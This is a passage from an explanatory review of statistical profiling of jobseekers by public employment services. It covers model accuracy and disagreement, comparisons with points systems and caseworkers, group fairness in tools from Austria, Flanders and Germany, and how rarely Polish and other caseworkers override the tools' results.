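The two models were similarly accurate but often flagged different people. When each flagged its top 10%, penalised regression was correct for about 35.1% of the people it flagged and gradient boosting for about 37.2%. About 28% of the people on either list were missing from the other, some 2,500 spells in the sample. Scaled up to the whole country, that would be roughly 125,000 spells a year in which an analyst's choice between two similar models decided whether someone was on the list. When each model flagged its top 25%, the share missing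 fell to about 16%.

The cut-off affected who was flagged as well as how many. Under ordinary logistic regression, the people flagged averaged 48 years old with the 10% cut-off and 40 with the 25% cut-off. The drop was much smaller in the other models. The lists also differed in their share of foreign nationals, even though the models did not use nationality as a predictor.

Bach and colleagues conclude that statistical profiling may be much less objective than it looks, because it replaces the caseworker's discretion with the developers'. The evidence supports this, but the consequence for policy is less clear. If two people have nearly the same risk, helping either one may do equal good, and a disagreement between models mainly reflects how similar the two people are. The disagreement matters more when an agency tells someone that their score proves they don't need help.

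The length of the training period made little difference. Models trained only on records from 2015 did slightly worse overall than those trained on six years of data, though ordinary and penalised regression did a little better on some measures. But Germany had no major economic shock between 2010 and 2016, so the test can't show how accurate the models would be during one. The outcome measure is also weak, because a spell counts as over when someone leaves the register, whether or not they have found a job.

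Evidence from other tools suggests that richer data may not make the predictions much more accurate, although Bach and colleagues think it would help, since their anonymised records lacked local unemployment rates and vacancies. Desiere and colleagues report that adding questions about personality, expectations and job search significantly improved a German model, but it was still only about 65% accurate. In Denmark, adding survey answers to administrative records made no substantial difference. The Dutch tool uses the jobseeker's own answers and the Flemish tool mainly official records, yet their published figures are almost the same. Much of what decides how long someone stays unemployed, such as which employers are hiring in a given month, hasn't happened yet when the agency makes its prediction.

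### Against a points system

A modestly accurate model may still be worth using if the alternative is worse. Agencies have to choose somehow, and points systems and caseworkers' impressions are also sometimes wrong, usually at a rate nobody has measured.

Junquera and Kern (2025), in *From rules to forests*, measured the accuracy of profiling in Catalonia. The Catalan employment service gives jobseekers between 0 and 139 points for employability, based on the economic outlook for their occupation and a questionnaire about experience and skills. People set the points by intuition, much as in Poland, and left out past spells of unemployment. The researchers trained statistical models on records from 2017 to 2020 and compared the models' accuracy with that of the points system on 11,082 unemployment spells from 2022. They excluded everyone who had joined a job programme during the spell, because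 otherwise a correct warning that led to effective help would have counted as a false alarm.

The points system had an AUC of 0.593, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. Logistic regression reached 0.646 and a random forest 0.735. With a cut-off halfway along the scale, the points system caught 85% of the people who became long-term unemployed, but it flagged about 80% of all jobseekers. The random forest caught 86% while flagging about 68%. The service also sorts people into groups for different kinds of help. Junquera and Kern treated placement in the groups with the most intensive help as a prediction of long-term unemployment, and found a precision of 39.5%, compared with about 36% for random selection.

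Junquera and Kern also checked calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual rates. This matters when caseworkers tell jobseekers their scores. Treated as probabilities, the points had an average error of 22 percentage points, compared with fewer than 4 for the random forest.

That second number makes the model look more accurate than it was. In the full set of 2022 spells, before the exclusions, the random forest's average error was almost 15 percentage points. It predicted that about 31% of spells would last a year, and about 17% did. The training data included 2020, when the pandemic raised the share of spells lasting a year to 33%, which probably explains much of the gap. The model was better at ranking spells by risk, with an AUC of 0.758 on the full set. An agency could have used it to decide whom to see first, but a caseworker who read out the percentages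 would have frightened people needlessly by overstating their risk.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the agency never presented the points system as a forecast. But a system for directing help can reasonably be judged on whether it can recognise the people likely to need it, and this one barely could. In Flanders, Desiere and colleagues give an accuracy of 67% for the model that replaced an older rule. Junquera and Kern cite a finding that the old rule was 58% accurate, but it was a very simple rule.

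### Against caseworkers

The evidence on caseworkers' forecasts also favours models, but there is less of it than some summaries suggest. In a pilot in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, caseworkers estimated after the first interview how long each jobseeker would be unemployed. They were too optimistic on average, and put too many people in the middle range of 150 to 200 days. The model made the same mistakes to a lesser degree and was right in about 60% of cases. But the researchers could observe unemployment only up to 150 days and had to estimate anything longer, which probably made the model less accurate. Switzerland didn't adopt the tool because it was too inaccurate and caseworkers didn't accept it.

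In Sweden, the employment service found that its model identified more of the people at risk than caseworkers did. But the model also wrongly flagged many more people, and when the service counted both kinds of error, the model and the caseworkers performed about equally well. Desiere and colleagues point out two flaws in the study. Caseworkers already had access to the model, so their judgements may have reflected its predictions. And some people may have found work because the agency helped them early, which would make a correct prediction look wrong.

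Junquera and Kern also cite a 2024 German study by van den Berg and colleagues, in which caseworkers' classifications had substantially lower sensitivity than a statistical model. All the evidence on sensitivity therefore favours the models. But the Swedish result shows why sensitivity alone is not enough, since anyone can raise it by flagging more people. A fair comparison would have the caseworker and the model flag the same number of people.

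### Better forecasts or more places?

An agency with money to spend could improve its model or help more people using the model it has. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) worked out when each is the better investment.

Their set-up has three quantities. The agency wants to find the worst-off share of jobseekers, β, and has the capacity to see a share α. The quality of its predictions is *R*², the proportion of the variation in outcomes that the model explains, from 0 for guesswork to 1 for perfect foresight. The value of the system, *V*, is the share of the worst-off whom the agency sees, which is sensitivity under another name. If outcomes and prediction errors follow a normal distribution, the value is

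*V*(α, β, *R*²) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); *R*) / β

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a share of the population into a cut-off on the bell curve. Φ₂ is the probability that a person's predicted and actual outcomes are both below their cut-offs, when the correlation between those outcomes is *R*. Dividing this probability by β gives the share of the worst-off whom the agency reaches.

The prediction-access ratio then compares the two investments:

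ratio = (gain in *V* from a small increase in α) / (gain in *V* from an equal increase in *R*²)

A ratio above 1 means that extra capacity does more good than an equal-sized improvement in prediction. The ratio doesn't include costs, so the agency has to compare those separately. If the ratio is 2, the agency should buy capacity unless that costs more than twice as much as improving prediction.

For an agency that wants to find the worst-off 15% of jobseekers, has the capacity to see 15% and uses a model with an *R*² of 0.15, the formula gives a value of about 32%. Raising capacity to 25% increases this to about 47%, while raising *R*² to 0.25 increases it to about 38%. The gain from the extra capacity is roughly 2.3 times the gain from the better model.

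Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that, for small steps, the ratio is at least 1 whenever *R*² is between 0.15 and 0.85, β is between 3% and 50%, and capacity is no larger than the group in need. When capacity is very small, the ratio becomes very large. They call prediction "a first and last-mile effort" because improving it helps more than adding capacity in two situations. The first is when the agency is choosing almost at random, so any information helps. The second is when predictions are almost perfect and there are just enough places for everyone in need.

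They then tested this on German records, predicting how many days each new jobseeker would stay unemployed. Their model had an *R*² of 0.15. An agency using it to choose whom to see would reach 28% of the long-term unemployed by seeing 10% of jobseekers, and 56% by seeing 25%, almost the same as in the earlier German study. Because the predictions are imperfect, the agency would have to see about 40% of all new jobseekers to reach three quarters of the long-term unemployed, although only 15% of jobseekers stay unemployed that long.

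In Bach and colleagues' study, moving from penalised regression to gradient boosting raised sensitivity from 27.4% to 29.0% at a 10% cut-off. Judging by the gain between the 10% and 25% cut-offs, the agency could get the same improvement by keeping the simpler model and seeing less than one extra jobseeker in every hundred. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compared a complex model with a decision tree small enough to print on one sheet of paper. The tree found between 1% and 8% fewer of the people at risk, but a caseworker could explain it.

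In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) extend the method to other choices. They define a "welfare surface", the best result an agency can achieve for each combination of data, capacity and goal, and compute it from real records without assuming a bell curve. A planner can use the surface's slope to see which investment would help most, then compare the gains with the costs. If the last euro spent on data achieves less than the last euro spent on capacity, the planner should move money from data to capacity.

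The German data fall into five groups: personal characteristics, status just before unemployment, the last job, employment history, and past dealings with the employment agency. Past dealings, which include earlier unemployment, benefits and job programmes, accounted for most of the gain from prediction. The costs of the data were unknown, so the study assumed for illustration that each group costs as much as expanding capacity by five percentage points. On that assumption, an agency should buy the most informative data before paying for more places.

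The Catalan points system ignored earlier unemployment, which was among the strongest predictors in Junquera and Kern's models. A short rule that used the jobseeker's history with the agency might close much of the accuracy gap between the points system and those models without any machine learning. Together, the Catalan and German results support checking rules against data more strongly than they support using complex models.

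The preference for capacity depends on the programme's goal, as the 2026 paper shows with a simulated programme of cash payments in Ethiopia. When the goal was to reach as many poor households as possible, extra capacity usually helped far more than extra data. When the goal gave more weight to the very poorest, with the same households and costs, better data was the more valuable investment across much of the range studied, and the planner did best by spending much of the initial budget on it.

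For jobseekers, the weakest assumption is that a false alarm does no harm. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues state it openly in the 2025 paper, and *V* counts only the people an agency finds. In the German figures, an agency that moves from a 10% to a 25% cut-off finds another 37 people at risk per 1,000 jobseekers, and flags another 113 who would have left unemployment within the year. If a flag means an early interview, as in the Netherlands, those 113 people lose about an hour and may find the conversation useful. If it means compulsory attendance, as in Kentucky, the agency would require about three people who didn't need the service to attend for every additional person it found who might need it.

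## Which groups do the tools disadvantage?

A profiling tool that is accurate overall can be much less accurate for some groups than for others. Critics who call a tool discriminatory usually complain either that it gives women, older people or migrants lower scores because the labour market treats them worse, or that it makes more mistakes about them. The first complaint can apply even to a tool whose predictions are perfectly accurate, so making the model more accurate would not resolve it.

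### The Austrian weights

The argument in Austria was mainly about lower scores. The AMAS equation that Holl and colleagues published subtracts 0.14 for women and a further 0.15 for women with care duties. According to *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, the head of AMS justified applying the care deduction only to women by pointing out that care duties had a minimal effect on men's job prospects in the data.

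The reference case in the equation is an Austrian man under 30 with compulsory schooling and a steady work record. Changing one or two of his characteristics gives these results:

| Jobseeker | *z* | Probability of reaching the short-term outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Man, with or without care duties | 0.10 | 52% |
| Woman | −0.04 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.19 | 45% |
| Man aged 30–49 | −0.03 | 49% |
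| Man with a health impairment | −0.57 | 36% |
| Man aged 50 or over | −0.60 | 35% |

Being a woman lowers this jobseeker's score by about three percentage points, and the weight for gender can't lower anyone's score by more than 3.5. Being over fifty and being in poor health each have about five times the effect, although gender got most of the public attention.

A difference of three percentage points can still change someone's group. A man who matches the reference case except for one short spell of past unemployment has a probability of 68%, which puts him in the high group. For a woman with the same record, *z* = 0.10 + 0.65 − 0.14 = 0.61, or 65%, which is just below the 66% threshold and puts her in the middle group. That helps her, because AMS planned to spend most of its money on the middle group. A similar deduction in the long-term model could move another woman from the middle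 group to the low one, though we can't tell how often from the short-term equation.

### The "harsh reality" defence

AMS replied that the model captured the "harsh reality" of a labour market that the agency had not created. This reply has some merit, because a model that ignored the obstacles facing mothers would overestimate their chances and place some of them in the high group, where they would lose help. Kayser-Bril (2019), in *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*, reports that the head of AMS, Johannes Kopf, did not deny that the algorithm was discriminatory, but argued that AMS was committed to spending half of its resources on women and that women were underrepresented in the low group.

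*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* answered that an accurate description of inequality can still make it worse, because low scores and reduced help would reinforce each other, mainly harming groups that employers already discriminate against. It also reported that the policy of equal funding for men and women, which AMS had cited as a protection, had recently ended.

They also doubted that the weights described reality very well. A single weight treats all women alike, although employers in some sectors prefer women. The occupation variable has only two values, production and services. The regional variable compares the number of people registering at a local office with the number finding work, so it may be a proxy for poverty or for the ethnic make-up of the district. Someone in a poor part of Vienna could lose points for living there, even though they can apply for jobs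 across the city.

Refugees had a more direct reason for concern, because a high proportion of them fell into the low group. AMS argued that this did not break anti-discrimination law because the model did not use ethnic descent. But the model used citizenship, and it had separate versions for people with a "migration background". AMS did not document how it defined "migration background", which very probably overlaps with ethnic descent.

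The word "reality" also suggests that each jobseeker has one true probability of finding work, which the model uncovers. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) calls this assumption questionable and notes that many arguments for including protected attributes, such as gender, rely on it. The German finding that similarly accurate models flag different people is a practical reason to doubt it too.

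Two specialists in discrimination law gave the journalist Kayser-Bril their opinions of the AMS system. Catherine Barnard of Cambridge considered it likely to breach the EU directive on equal treatment of men and women at work, and said that the advisers' power to overrule it "would be no defense". Miriam Kullmann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business saw no way to justify it. AMS maintained that it complied with all the anti-discrimination rules.

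### Why accurate scores can produce unequal errors

The two complaints are connected, because a group with lower average prospects will usually suffer more false alarms even if every score is right. Suppose that a tool gives everyone a risk of either 60% or 20%, that these figures are correct for both of two groups, and that the agency flags everyone at 60%. The numbers are invented:

| | Group X | Group Y |
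|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged, at 60% risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who find work anyway | 20 | 8 |
| All people who find work | 60 | 72 |
| Share of those finding work whom the tool had flagged | 33% | 11% |
| Share of the long-term unemployed whom the tool missed | 25% | 57% |

A score of 60% means the same thing in both groups. But among people who will find work, members of group X are three times as likely as members of group Y to be wrongly flagged. In group Y, the tool instead misses more than half of the people who become long-term unemployed. Any model whose scores mean the same for both groups will have different rates of at least one kind of error, unless the groups have the same overall risk or the predictions are perfect.

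Desiere and Struyven (2020), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers*, looked at people who had found work and compared how often the Flemish model had wrongly flagged them as high risk. At the cut-off that made the model most accurate, this mistake was 2.6 times as likely for jobseekers of foreign origin as for the rest. The model did not use origin as a predictor, but it used characteristics that correlate with origin, such as language skills. It also wrongly flagged older people and people with disabilities more often.

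A simple rule-based approach was less accurate than the model, but its false alarms were spread more evenly across groups. Desiere and Struyven drew a curve to help policymakers choose between accuracy and equity. For each cut-off, it shows how accurate the model is and how unequal its false alarms are. In Flanders, greater accuracy came with greater inequality, and the inequality was largest at strict cut-offs, where the model flags few people. An agency that flagged everyone would treat the groups identically but would learn nothing about whom to help first.

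The figure of 2.6 does not show that the model overestimated the risk for people of foreign origin, because the ratio in the invented example is 3 even though every score there is correct. To find out whether the Flemish scores were wrong, an auditor would have to compare people with the same score and see whether those of foreign origin found work more often than the others.

### AMAS and young women in Vienna

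In the first test of AMAS on outside data, the tool's mistakes did not follow the pattern the published gender weight might suggest. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling: The AMAS Case*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) used records of 678 jobseekers under 25 who registered in Vienna in 2014. They rebuilt the model for young adults from coefficients AMS had published and tested it on 30% of the sample, about 200 people. The model could place them only in the high or middle group, because the low group was closed to people of this age.

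The model misclassified about a third of them. Women in the test were 9 percentage points more likely than men to find work, but the model was 19 points more likely to put them in the high group. The published measures imply that it put about a fifth of the women there and fewer than one in fifty of the men. Half of the roughly twenty people in the high group did not find work, and nearly all of those were women. AMS's plan would have given those who didn't find work less help because the model overestimated their chances.

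Ten mistakes are too few for a precise estimate, and the result applies only to young people in one city. It doesn't contradict the weight of −0.14, which comes from the equation for people with a complete four-year record. But it suggests that the sign of a single weight doesn't reliably show whom a tool's mistakes will harm.

Achterhold and colleagues tried several ways to correct the imbalance. One method adjusted the finished predictions to make error rates similar for both sexes. Among people who did not find work, the gap between women and men in wrong high-group placements fell from 19 points to 4, but the overall rate of such mistakes rose from 7% to 11%. The adjustment would have wrongly denied help to fewer women but more men. Training a new model with a fairness constraint closed the gap completely, with a smaller loss of accuracy. Of its high-group placements, 49% were right,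 compared with 55% for an ordinary regression. Achterhold and colleagues conclude that most of the methods improved fairness without compromising performance, which is generous given these losses of accuracy.

### Leaving out gender and nationality

One remedy is to remove protected attributes from the data, known as "fairness through unawareness". Kern, Bach and colleagues (2024), in *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact*, tested this on the German labour market records that Bach and colleagues had used. They trained every model with and without gender and nationality, and found that removing them hardly changed overall performance. If the same was true in Austria, AMS could have dropped the most controversial weight and lost very little accuracy.

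But removing the attributes did not make the groups equal. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling: A German Case Study* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, used only models without gender or nationality and compared whom they would select for help. The main measure was the statistical parity difference, which is the share of one group that the tool selects minus the share of another. The researchers calculated it for everyone, and again for people with a high school diploma, in case education explained the gap. They also measured consistency, or how often people with similar records get the same result. The 2024 version added the difference in false negative rates, which shows whether the tool misses a larger share of the long-term unemployed in one group than in another.

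These are the 2021 results for gradient boosting, the most accurate model, in percentage points:

| Who gets help | Women compared with men | Foreign nationals compared with Germans | Same, among people with a diploma |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10% at highest risk | +3 | −6 | −3 |
| The 25% at highest risk | +7 | −12 | −7 |
| The 50% in the middle | −3 | +23 | +19 |
| *Actual long-term unemployment* | *+1* | *−2* | *−2* |

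The model exaggerates the real differences in the first two rows. Women's spells of unemployment were only 1 percentage point more likely than men's to last over a year, but women were 7 percentage points more likely to be among the 25% the model rated at highest risk. Gender was not an input to the model, but some of its inputs correlate with gender, such as part-time work, which is more common among women. Education accounted for only part of the gap between Germans and foreign nationals.

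Kern and colleagues also suspected that older records might contain more discrimination, so they trained a second set of models on the most recent year alone. The gaps stayed much the same. The type of model mattered more. With the 25% cut-off, a random forest selected foreign nationals 13 percentage points less often than Germans, while ordinary logistic regression selected them 1 point more often.

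Accuracy can differ between groups even when a tool selects them at equal rates. In the 2024 version, the predictions were about as accurate for women as for jobseekers overall, but less accurate for some groups of foreign nationals.

### When a lower score brings more help

The third row of the German table uses the same model and scores as the first two, but the agency helps people whose scores fall in the middle half, much as AMS planned. Foreign nationals were less likely than Germans to get help when the agency chose the people at highest risk. When it chose the middle half, they were 23 percentage points more likely to get it, because more of their scores fell there. Women went from an advantage to a small disadvantage.

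Choosing the middle group also lowered consistency to 0.77, from 0.93 with the 10% cut-off. One reason is that a middle group has two boundaries, and people with nearly identical records can fall on opposite sides of either one.

Whether a low score hurts a group therefore depends on what the agency does with it. In Flanders, counsellors first contact people with poor predicted chances, so someone of foreign origin whose score is wrongly low may get an early phone call they didn't need. In Austria, a migrant with an unfairly low score could have lost access to the more expensive programmes. They could also have had less time with an adviser, because AMS wanted advisers to have more time for the middle group.

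Early attention helps jobseekers only if it is supportive. *Digitalisation in Public Employment and Guidance Services*, a presentation that draws on the Flemish research, distinguishes between services that support jobseekers and services that monitor them. The Flemish agency has since added a dashboard that shows how much effort jobseekers make to find work. According to Zwaenepoel and Zanoni (2025), the agency introduced it to make decisions fairer, but measuring jobseekers this way also changes who counts as vulnerable. If a flag leads to closer checks on someone's job search, the extra false alarms place an extra burden on people of foreign origin.

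An agency may also want to select some groups more often than others. German law requires the employment service to improve women's chances in the labour market and remove existing disadvantages. Kern and colleagues suggest that, where a model gives women higher risk scores, the service could accept the difference and use it to direct more help to women. Forcing the scores to be equal would remove that extra help.

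### Fair predictions and the gender gap

Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, tested this idea by simulating the effect on unemployment itself. They used Swiss records from 2003, covering about 100,000 unemployed people aged 24 to 55. Long-term unemployment was 43.6% among women and 39.7% among men, a gap of 3.9 points. The records covered six job programmes, though most people had not joined any. By comparing outcomes with and without each programme, they estimated how much it would help different kinds of people.

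They then simulated two policies. One gave priority to the people at highest risk, and the other followed the Austrian plan of concentrating on people at medium risk. They also ran versions in which the predictions had to meet a fairness standard. Statistical parity requires the tool to flag equal shares of women and men. Equality of opportunity, in this setting, requires equal sensitivity, meaning that the tool identifies the same share of long-term unemployed women as of long-term unemployed men.

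Both standards made the policies less effective at reducing long-term unemployment overall and at closing the gap between women and men. For the policy of helping the highest-risk people first, the likely reason is that women were at higher risk, so ranking by risk gives them more of the places, while a rule of equal shares would give some of those places to men who need them less.

The Austrian approach was no more efficient than helping the people at highest risk. This is evidence against AMS's main argument for withholding expensive programmes from people with low chances of finding work, although the Swiss programmes and labour market of 2003 may differ from Austria's. Matching people to programmes by expected benefit instead of risk worked best, reducing both long-term unemployment and the gender gap.

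Zezulka and Genin chose to study gender, so their simulation provides little evidence about nationality, where the gap in long-term unemployment was four times as large as the gender gap. Among foreign nationals, 51.5% became long-term unemployed, compared with 35.7% of Swiss citizens.

Zezulka and Genin also explain why a tool that passes a fairness test before its launch can fail it afterwards. When help works, a correct flag looks like a false alarm in the records, so the more a training course helps women, the more mistakes the tool appears to make about them. They therefore want agencies to forecast the unemployment gap that a tool and the policy attached to it would produce, and to compare it with the existing gap.

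## Do caseworkers correct the tool?

A caseworker who notices a wrong score can prevent a wrong decision by changing the result. In Poland, the software proposed a profile, and the caseworker could accept it or choose another. Caseworkers overrode fewer than 4% of profiles over the years the scheme ran.

### Two Polish figures

Some accounts give a much lower figure, 0.58%. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, take it from a letter that the labour ministry sent to the heads of local offices in 2015. They present it as the share of all profiles, without saying which months it covers. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues, citing the ministry's statistical reports, write that caseworkers accepted 99.4% of the proposed profiles in the first six months. The lower figure therefore covers the launch in 2014, when caseworkers changed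 about six of every 1,000 profiles, and is consistent with the fewer than 40 per 1,000 they changed over the whole period.

The launch was unusual because offices had to profile everyone already on the register as well as new arrivals. About half of the staff who did the profiling made no overrides, and in 32% of offices nobody made one. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues think overrides probably became more common later. The ministry knew staff were avoiding overrides, so it added a list of ready-made reasons to the software to encourage more of them. We can't tell how much the list helped, because the initial rush also ended and the ministry recalibrated the formula in 2015.

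In 2019 the researchers surveyed 190 offices, choosing one employee at random from those who did the profiling in each. They asked what these employees did when a result seemed wrong:

| How often the caseworker changed a result that seemed wrong | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Always | 18% |
| Usually | 40% |
| About half the time | 9% |
| Usually not | 24% |
| Never | 9% |

These answers are hard to reconcile with an override rate below 4%. If "usually" means three quarters of the time and "usually not" means one quarter, respondents would on average have changed a little under 60% of the results they thought were wrong. The overall override rate could then be below 4% only if they disagreed with no more than about 7% of results.

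*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) tries to explain why caseworkers were reluctant to override the software even though they were critical of it. Some respondents may have exaggerated how often they acted on their own judgement. Others may not have needed to override the result because they had already influenced it through the answers they entered.

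### The cost of disagreeing

Caseworkers had to type a justification only if they changed the proposed profile. The software logged the change, and a warning highlighted in green reminded them of this. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give the required justification as one reason for the low override rate, since writing it took time and the ministry could check it.

Staff had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each caseworker responsible for helping them back to work. The average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and 69% of interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less. Each interview had sixteen questions, which left 15 to 20 seconds per question. Taking two minutes to write a justification would have made the average interview more than a third longer.

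The ministry's handbook also described the purpose of overrides narrowly. It told staff they could change the profile when they sensed a discrepancy between a jobseeker's attitude and answers. This would help caseworkers spot dishonest answers but not errors in the formula itself.

Caseworkers could also have practical reasons to leave someone in the third profile, which closed off the regular job programmes. In one office, they met people in that profile as rarely as twice a year, but people in the second up to once a week. One caseworker called it "a big plus" that she didn't have to take care of people in the third profile, because she had more time for those she could help. Offices with better results also received extra money, which they could pay out as staff bonuses. Moving someone out of the third profile therefore meant more work, possibly for a client less likely to improve the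 office's results.

### Changing the answers instead of the result

Caseworkers had to fit what jobseekers told them into fixed lists of answers, and the ministry advised them not to show jobseekers the questionnaire or the options. In the 2019 survey, 82% said they reworded questions in at least half of their interviews, and 61% said at least half included answers the list didn't cover. Some caseworkers skipped questions when they thought they already knew the answer.

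Caseworkers could reasonably interpret many answers in more than one way. For example, a jobseeker might be willing to commute for three hours a day, but only for a good wage, and the caseworker had to decide whether that counted as willingness.

The list of reasons why a jobseeker might struggle to find work did not include homelessness, so caseworkers chose other reasons. One chose "too much competition" when she thought the main obstacle was having no address, and a lack of job-search and self-presentation skills when she thought it was hygiene. Others looked for a listed problem that the person also had, such as poor health. Caseworkers also said they made sure homeless people were placed in the third profile whatever their score.

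A single answer could change a jobseeker's profile. The invented jobseeker scored 62 points, just inside the third profile, which started above 59. Seven of those points came from her saying that she would rather stay out of work than take a minimum-wage job. If the caseworker had recorded that she would take one on certain conditions, the answer would have added only 1 point. Her total of 56 would have put her in the second profile, and the caseworker would have counted as agreeing with the software in the ministry's statistics.

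Most of the evidence for this kind of adjustment comes from interviews, which show that it happened but not how often. Adjustment is also hard to distinguish from ordinary interpretation, because a caseworker who chose the closest answer to a vague reply may have had no result in mind. The ministry kept the points secret, so caseworkers who wanted a particular result had to learn from experience which answers produced it.

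The ministry nevertheless treated the low override rate as evidence that the tool worked. Its statistical reports proposed relying on staff's intuition and treating an override as a sign that the tool had misjudged someone. But the same reports acknowledged that staff avoided overrides. The ministry also considered changing the formula to predict overrides and apply them in advance, though the reports don't suggest that it did. It did use earlier overrides as one argument for moving the boundaries between profiles.

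### Four influences on oversight

Research on why people fail to correct computers has mostly looked for the cause in how people think. One common explanation is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that this research has neglected the conditions in which caseworkers do their jobs. Her framework combines research on human–computer interaction with research on "street-level bureaucracy", which examines how frontline officials shape policy through everyday decisions. She applies it to the Polish tool in a mixed-methods study. (The wider Polish project drew on the 2019 survey, interviews, internal ministry documents and official statistics.)

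She identifies four kinds of factors that affect oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish evidence offers examples of all four.

Mistakes were hard to identify because no legal rule specified who belonged in which profile. A caseworker who thought the software had chosen the wrong profile had no official standard to cite, but still had to give written reasons for changing it.

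Organisation includes managers' instructions as well as caseloads and interview times. One senior manager told employees to find motivated people in the first profile and give them training, because this would improve the office's results and earn bonuses. The manager called this "picking raisins". The law allowed such help only in justified cases. The instruction gave staff more reason to consider who would improve the figures than whether the software had profiled someone correctly.

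Professionalism concerns how caseworkers understand their role and whether they feel responsible for the decision. In the 2019 survey, 18% of caseworkers always changed results that seemed wrong and 9% never did, although they all used the same software under the same law. Differences between offices and in how caseworkers understood their job may each explain part of this variation.

The tool made accepting a profile easier than changing it. A different design could have required a short reason for both choices, or for neither.

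These categories overlap. The software's logging of every override is a matter of technology, but it worried staff because the ministry could check up on them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska discuss electronic surveillance under policy in their 2022 article. An agency can use the framework to find out what might be discouraging staff from correcting a tool, but not to estimate how many more mistakes they would catch if interviews lasted ten minutes longer.

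### France, Denmark and Sweden

*Algorithmic Profiling in Public Employment Services* (Sirman-Winkler, Szafran and Wang, 2024) reviews research on how such tools affect caseworkers and jobseekers. It covers nine qualitative studies from six countries, selected from nearly 2,900 articles. Several of the studies concern dashboards, case-management systems or automated paperwork rather than a score that predicts unemployment. The review is therefore better evidence of how caseworkers adapt to new software than of how often they override a profile.

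Agencies introduced these systems partly to save time, but the review finds that they increased the administrative burden. One Danish caseworker kept a separate summary document for every client, because the official system couldn't display several notes at once. In Rotterdam, some staff entered information incorrectly because they didn't know how the dashboard defined its terms. A tool's results can therefore be wrong because of data the caseworker entered, and the caseworker may not know it.

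The French study in the review, *The stealth legitimization of a controversial policy tool*, is more directly about profiling. Delpierre, Demazière and El Fatihi interviewed and observed advisers at Pôle Emploi, the French employment service. Sirman-Winkler and colleagues report that some advisers ignored the tools and entered the data only after making their own diagnosis. Others used the tools to check a diagnosis, and others left most of the diagnosis to the tools.

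A high rate of agreement between advisers and the tool could mean that advisers let it make the diagnosis, or that they decided without it and then entered data to fit their decision.

Older French advisers with public-sector employment status resisted the tool more than younger ones. Acceptance at Pôle Emploi gradually grew, partly through changes in recruitment and employment status. The agency also stopped using the word "profiling", which had caused tension, and began showing advisers which factors affected a score. Explanations can help advisers spot mistakes, but Pôle Emploi's managers also hoped they would persuade more advisers to accept the tool. Increased use after such a change therefore doesn't show that advisers had become better at checking the scores.

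New recruits received nine days of training, which focused on the computer systems and no longer covered the human or social sciences. *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a policy brief from AUTO-WELF, a research project in eight European countries, describes many caseworkers losing specialist knowledge as automated systems spread. Caseworkers trained mainly to operate the software may have the power to overrule it but lack the knowledge to do so sensibly.

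Danish caseworkers had more freedom. One described being able to interpret categories flexibly as "artistic freedom". Caseworkers also added information that the official groups didn't capture, such as a client's mental illness. In one study, they doubted that anyone should try to predict people's futures. The Danish profiling tool only offered advice, so a caseworker could disregard it without formally changing anything. An override rate is therefore less informative there than in Poland.

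The review cites Berman's finding that Sweden's employment service chose a machine-learning model over a statistical one that was almost as accurate and much more transparent. That choice makes scores harder for caseworkers to challenge, because they are less able to see when a score depends on, say, an outdated entry about someone's health.

### What an override rate can't show

Imagine three offices that each profile 1,000 people and override 20 results, or 2%. The figures are invented:

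| Office | Results staff would disagree with | Avoided by adjusting answers | Overridden | Left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential | 200 | 0 | 20 | 180 |
| Satisfied | 25 | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Adjusting | 200 | 175 | 20 | 5 |

A ministry that sees only the 2% can't tell the three offices apart. Staff in the deferential office let through 180 results that they think are wrong, while staff in the satisfied office mostly agree with the tool. Staff in the adjusting office disagree with it as often as those in the deferential office, but they change the answers first to get the result they want.

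When nobody adjusts the answers, the override rate is the product of two other rates:

override rate = share of results staff disagree with × share of those results they change

In the deferential office this is 20% × 10%, and in the satisfied office it is 2.5% × 80%. Both give 2%.

An agency could measure the two rates separately by asking caseworkers to record their own judgement for a random sample of jobseekers before they see the tool's result. The Swiss pilot in Fribourg showed that this is practical. The agency could then see how often the caseworker and the tool disagreed, and which of them prevailed.

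To detect adjusted answers, an agency could log every change a caseworker makes to the questionnaire and look at scores near the cut-offs. In Poland, if far more people than expected scored just below 60 points and far fewer just above, that would suggest staff were keeping people out of the third profile. Some unevenness would occur anyway because the answers carry fixed numbers of points, so a second caseworker could repeat a sample of interviews without seeing the original answers. Large differences would show that the result depended heavily on who asked the questions, though not necessarily that anyone had influenced it on purpose.

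The agency could also give staff fictional cases in which some results contain a known mistake, such as the wrong age or a missing qualification, and count how many of the mistakes they correct. It should include correct results too, because a caseworker who changes every result would catch every mistake.

None of this shows whether caseworkers are right when they disagree with the tool on a real case. To find out, the agency has to compare their judgements with later outcomes, but those outcomes also depend on the help each person receives. Where little is at stake, such as the date of a first interview, the agency could settle some disagreements at random, following the caseworker in half and the tool in the other half, and then compare how the two groups fared. It would need to decide in advance what counts as a good result.

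The direction of an override also matters, though the statistics count moves in either direction as human correction. A caseworker who moves a jobseeker out of the third profile gives them access to job programmes, while one who moves a jobseeker into it on a suspicion about their attitude takes that access away.

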